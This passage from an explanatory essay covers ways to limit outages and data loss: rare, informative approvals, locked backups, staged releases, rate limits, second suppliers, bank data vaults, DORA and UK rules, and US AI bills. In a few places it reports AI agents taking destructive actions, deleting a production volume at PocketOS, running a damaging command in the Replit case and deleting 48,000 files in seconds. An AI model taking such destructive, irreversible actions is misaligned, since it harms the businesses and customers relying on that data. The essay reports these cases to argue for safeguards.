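Approvals work best when they are rare. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and two of them are destructive, a person who sees only those two has time to check what each volume contains. Reviewing all 200 at a minute each would take more than three hours, and most people would soon stop reading. Each approval request should describe the consequences, for example that the volume holds the production database and that a patient made a booking two minutes ago. The volume identifier at PocketOS did not include this information.

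### Copies that production credentials cannot erase

A backup offers little protection against an agent that can also delete it. The usual solution is to keep backups in a separate account, where the production system can add new copies but can't change or delete old ones. Many storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone, including the account's administrator, from deleting a copy before a set date. A locked copy would probably have saved Code Spaces. However, a company has to keep paying to store a huge file that somebody locked by mistake, and it can't easily remove personal data from a locked copy when a customer has a legal right to have it deleted.

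Restoring the booking company's copy from two in the morning would still leave fifteen hours of bookings missing. Many databases keep a log of every change, so engineers can restore the night's copy and then replay the log up to the moment before the accident. This also repairs damage from a bad command inside the database, as in the Replit case. A delay on deleting whole volumes wouldn't stop such a command. The log needs the same protection as the backup.

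Keeping one backup with a different supplier is safer still. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the systems of a fund that managed $124 billion. Copies in another region did not prevent the loss, and the article credits a backup outside Google with saving the fund's data. Google later said backups in its own storage service had also survived, so the fund might not have lost everything even without the outside copy.

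According to Google, the deletion happened because its staff had left a field blank in an internal tool, which then scheduled the fund's systems to be deleted after one year. Google sent no warning because the fund hadn't requested the deletion. The delay didn't help because nobody knew the deletion was scheduled.

On 20 May 2026, less than a month after Railway recovered PocketOS's data, its supplier Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the company offline. Railway's customers lost their service, which can happen even when no data is deleted.

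Companies also need to practise restoring their data, because backups can stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted a production database by mistake. The staff then discovered the regular backups had been failing. They recovered most of the data from a copy the same engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

Suppose a backup system silently breaks once every two years on average, and the company repairs it at the next test. The chance that it is broken on a random day is about 21% with yearly tests and about 2% with monthly tests. Rehearsing a restoration also shows how long it takes. At one gigabyte a second, restoring the 858 terabytes that South Korea lost would have taken about ten days even if a backup had existed.

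Rehearsing a restore from backup takes engineers' time and requires spare machines. The rehearsal should run in a separate environment, because someone could otherwise overwrite the live database with an old copy.

### Staged releases and limits on speed

A supplier can keep a fault from reaching all its customers by releasing each change to a small group first and waiting before continuing, as CrowdStrike now does. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 0.1% of the affected machines, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided that a person or an automated check had stopped the release in time.

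The first group must be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault appears on one machine in 1,000 during the waiting period, a group of 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of revealing it and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Even a large group would miss a dormant fault like Microsoft's. The waiting period also delays security fixes.

A speed limit restricts how much automation can remove or change within a given time. After the October 2025 outage, AWS announced such a limit for the safeguard that had taken too many load balancers out of service. Suppose 100 servers handle a load that needs 70, and a faulty health check reports that 60 have failed. Without a limit, the system removes all 60 and overloads the remaining 40. If it could remove only ten servers every ten minutes, it would take half an hour to get down to 70, and engineers could switch off the health check before then.

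The limit slows recovery when the health check is right. If 20 servers really have failed, the system can remove only ten at first. Ten of the remaining 90 are still broken, so about 11% of requests fail until the system removes them.

Speed limits can apply to agents too. If a limit had allowed 100 deletions a minute, the agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds would have deleted about 170 in that time. But limiting the number of requests wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything. A limit would need to cover how much data each command affects as well as the number of commands.

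After the outage, AWS also announced that it had switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add checks against incorrect plans. It planned to make one of EC2's internal systems accept less new work when its queue was long, the remedy that worked in the retry-storm example. It was also building tests of how the lease managers recover, to supplement its existing tests of how the system copes with growth. These changes closely match the causes AWS identified, but the fixes and tests were unfinished when AWS announced them, and only another large disturbance would show how well they work.

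### Isolated groups and second suppliers

A cloud service can also limit a failure by assigning customers to different groups of servers. Suppose a service has eight servers, and one customer's faulty agent sends requests that crash every server it uses. If the service divides the servers into four fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose both of their servers. If it spreads customers evenly over all 28 possible pairs, only about 4% lose both. Another 43% lose one and have to rely on the other, so each server needs spare capacity.

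Isolation fails if the isolated groups share a dependency. AWS ran its three Enactors independently, but they all applied the same regional plan, because one plan made capacity much simpler to manage. For about an hour and a half during the October outage, some Redshift customers around the world couldn't run queries with their usual credentials, because a defect made Redshift rely on a service in Northern Virginia.

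Customers who had set up DynamoDB to copy their tables to other regions could use those copies that night, although updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late. A second supplier would also protect a company if its main supplier failed everywhere or blocked its account.

But a second supplier adds complexity, which can cause outages of its own. AWS's support centre switched to another region in an emergency, as planned, but a system that holds account information then began giving invalid answers, which blocked legitimate customers. The designers had only prepared for that system to give no answer.

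The balance is easy to express. Let *u* be the hours a year that the main supplier is down, *s* the chance that the switch to a second one fails, and *a* the hours of outage that the extra software causes. Ignoring the rare times when both suppliers are down, the company is offline for about

*us* + *a*

hours a year. If *u* is 9, *s* is 10% and *a* is 2, the second supplier cuts the outages from 9 hours to 2.9. If the extra software is unreliable and *a* is 9, the total rises to 9.9 hours and the company would have done better with one supplier. A small company with few engineers may well be in the second position. It could instead keep a copy of its data with a second supplier and accept a slow restart there.

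Switching suppliers also works less well when everyone does it at once. If three equal suppliers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other two would need to run at 120%. Applying the N-1 rule for power grids would limit each supplier to two-thirds of capacity, and somebody would have to pay for the unused third.

The same objection applies to using several AI models, as Hammond and colleagues recommend. If agents are split equally among ten models, and each model has an independent 3% chance of a serious fault in a given month, the chance of at least one fault that month is about 26%, compared with 3% for a single model. However, each fault affects only a tenth of the agents. This trade-off is good for society, which can absorb small failures more easily than one huge failure, but less clearly good for a company that would be ruined by the loss of a single database.

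### Data vaults for banks

The American financial industry set up Sheltered Harbor, a nonprofit, in 2015 to prepare for the loss of a bank's records. It sets standards for copying customers' account data every night into an encrypted vault that is separate from the bank's network, where nobody can alter the copies. Because every participating bank uses the same format, another institution or a service provider can load the data and give customers access to their accounts if the bank's systems stay down.

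The bank has to choose that partner in advance and practise with it. A nightly copy misses the current day's transactions, so bank A in the payments example would recover its position from the night before and still need other banks' records for the rest. The scheme is voluntary, and no bank is publicly known to have needed its vault in a real emergency, so the evidence for its value comes from its design and from exercises. Other sectors would find the scheme harder to adopt because their records can be much less uniform than account balances, as medical histories are.

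### Rules for critical technology suppliers

Banks can protect their own records, but no single bank can make a large cloud provider more reliable. The European Union and the United Kingdom have therefore given financial regulators direct authority over some technology suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers companies that provide information and communications technology (ICT) to financial firms. To decide which of these suppliers are critical, regulators consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, how much critical work depends on it, and how easily customers could replace it. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), regulators started from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep. The registers are also useful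 to the firms because they show some of the dependencies that many companies haven't mapped.

The first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says they include large cloud providers, data centre operators, network companies and financial technology specialists. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. DORA exempts some suppliers however important they are. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists financial firms that serve other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group or one country, and certain payment systems that already have equivalent supervision.

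EU regulators can inspect a designated supplier and make recommendations. They can fine it for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, but they can't directly force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the supplier, but this is hard to do when banks can't easily replace it.

The UK Treasury designated its first critical third parties on 10 July 2026: the local or regional companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervision began three days later. The reason was the risk that one failure could affect many firms or markets at once, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The rules had existed since January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after designation, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical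 Third Parties* points out, so they applied to no supplier for the first 18 months.

Designated suppliers must follow six broad rules, including acting prudently, managing risks effectively and being open with regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these rules with the principles that financial firms already follow. The rules apply whatever causes a failure, so they would cover an accident caused by a supplier's own software agent.

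Neither of these first lists included OpenAI or Anthropic, although a fault in one of their models could reach many banks through products that other companies build. Reed and colleagues explain that such a fault is hard to regulate because the developer doesn't know how customers will use the model, customers may never hear about the weaknesses the developer knows of, and some risks appear only when products from several companies interact. They argue that regulators should divide responsibility according to what each company knows and controls, with the regulated firm still primarily responsible. They also think supervision after the event is becoming ineffective for managing risk, and it is certainly ineffective against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

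### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law for AI developers in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

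The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties.

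The draft's most relevant provision for accidents would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the PocketOS case, the car rental firms might count as third parties and Anthropic as the developer. Liability would give a developer a strong reason to make its models more careful with deletions. But Anthropic controlled neither the token's permissions nor the missing delay, and a rule that put the whole cost on the developer would give PocketOS and Railway little reason to fix them. For much the same reason, Reed and colleagues object to placing the full burden on one party.

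Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.
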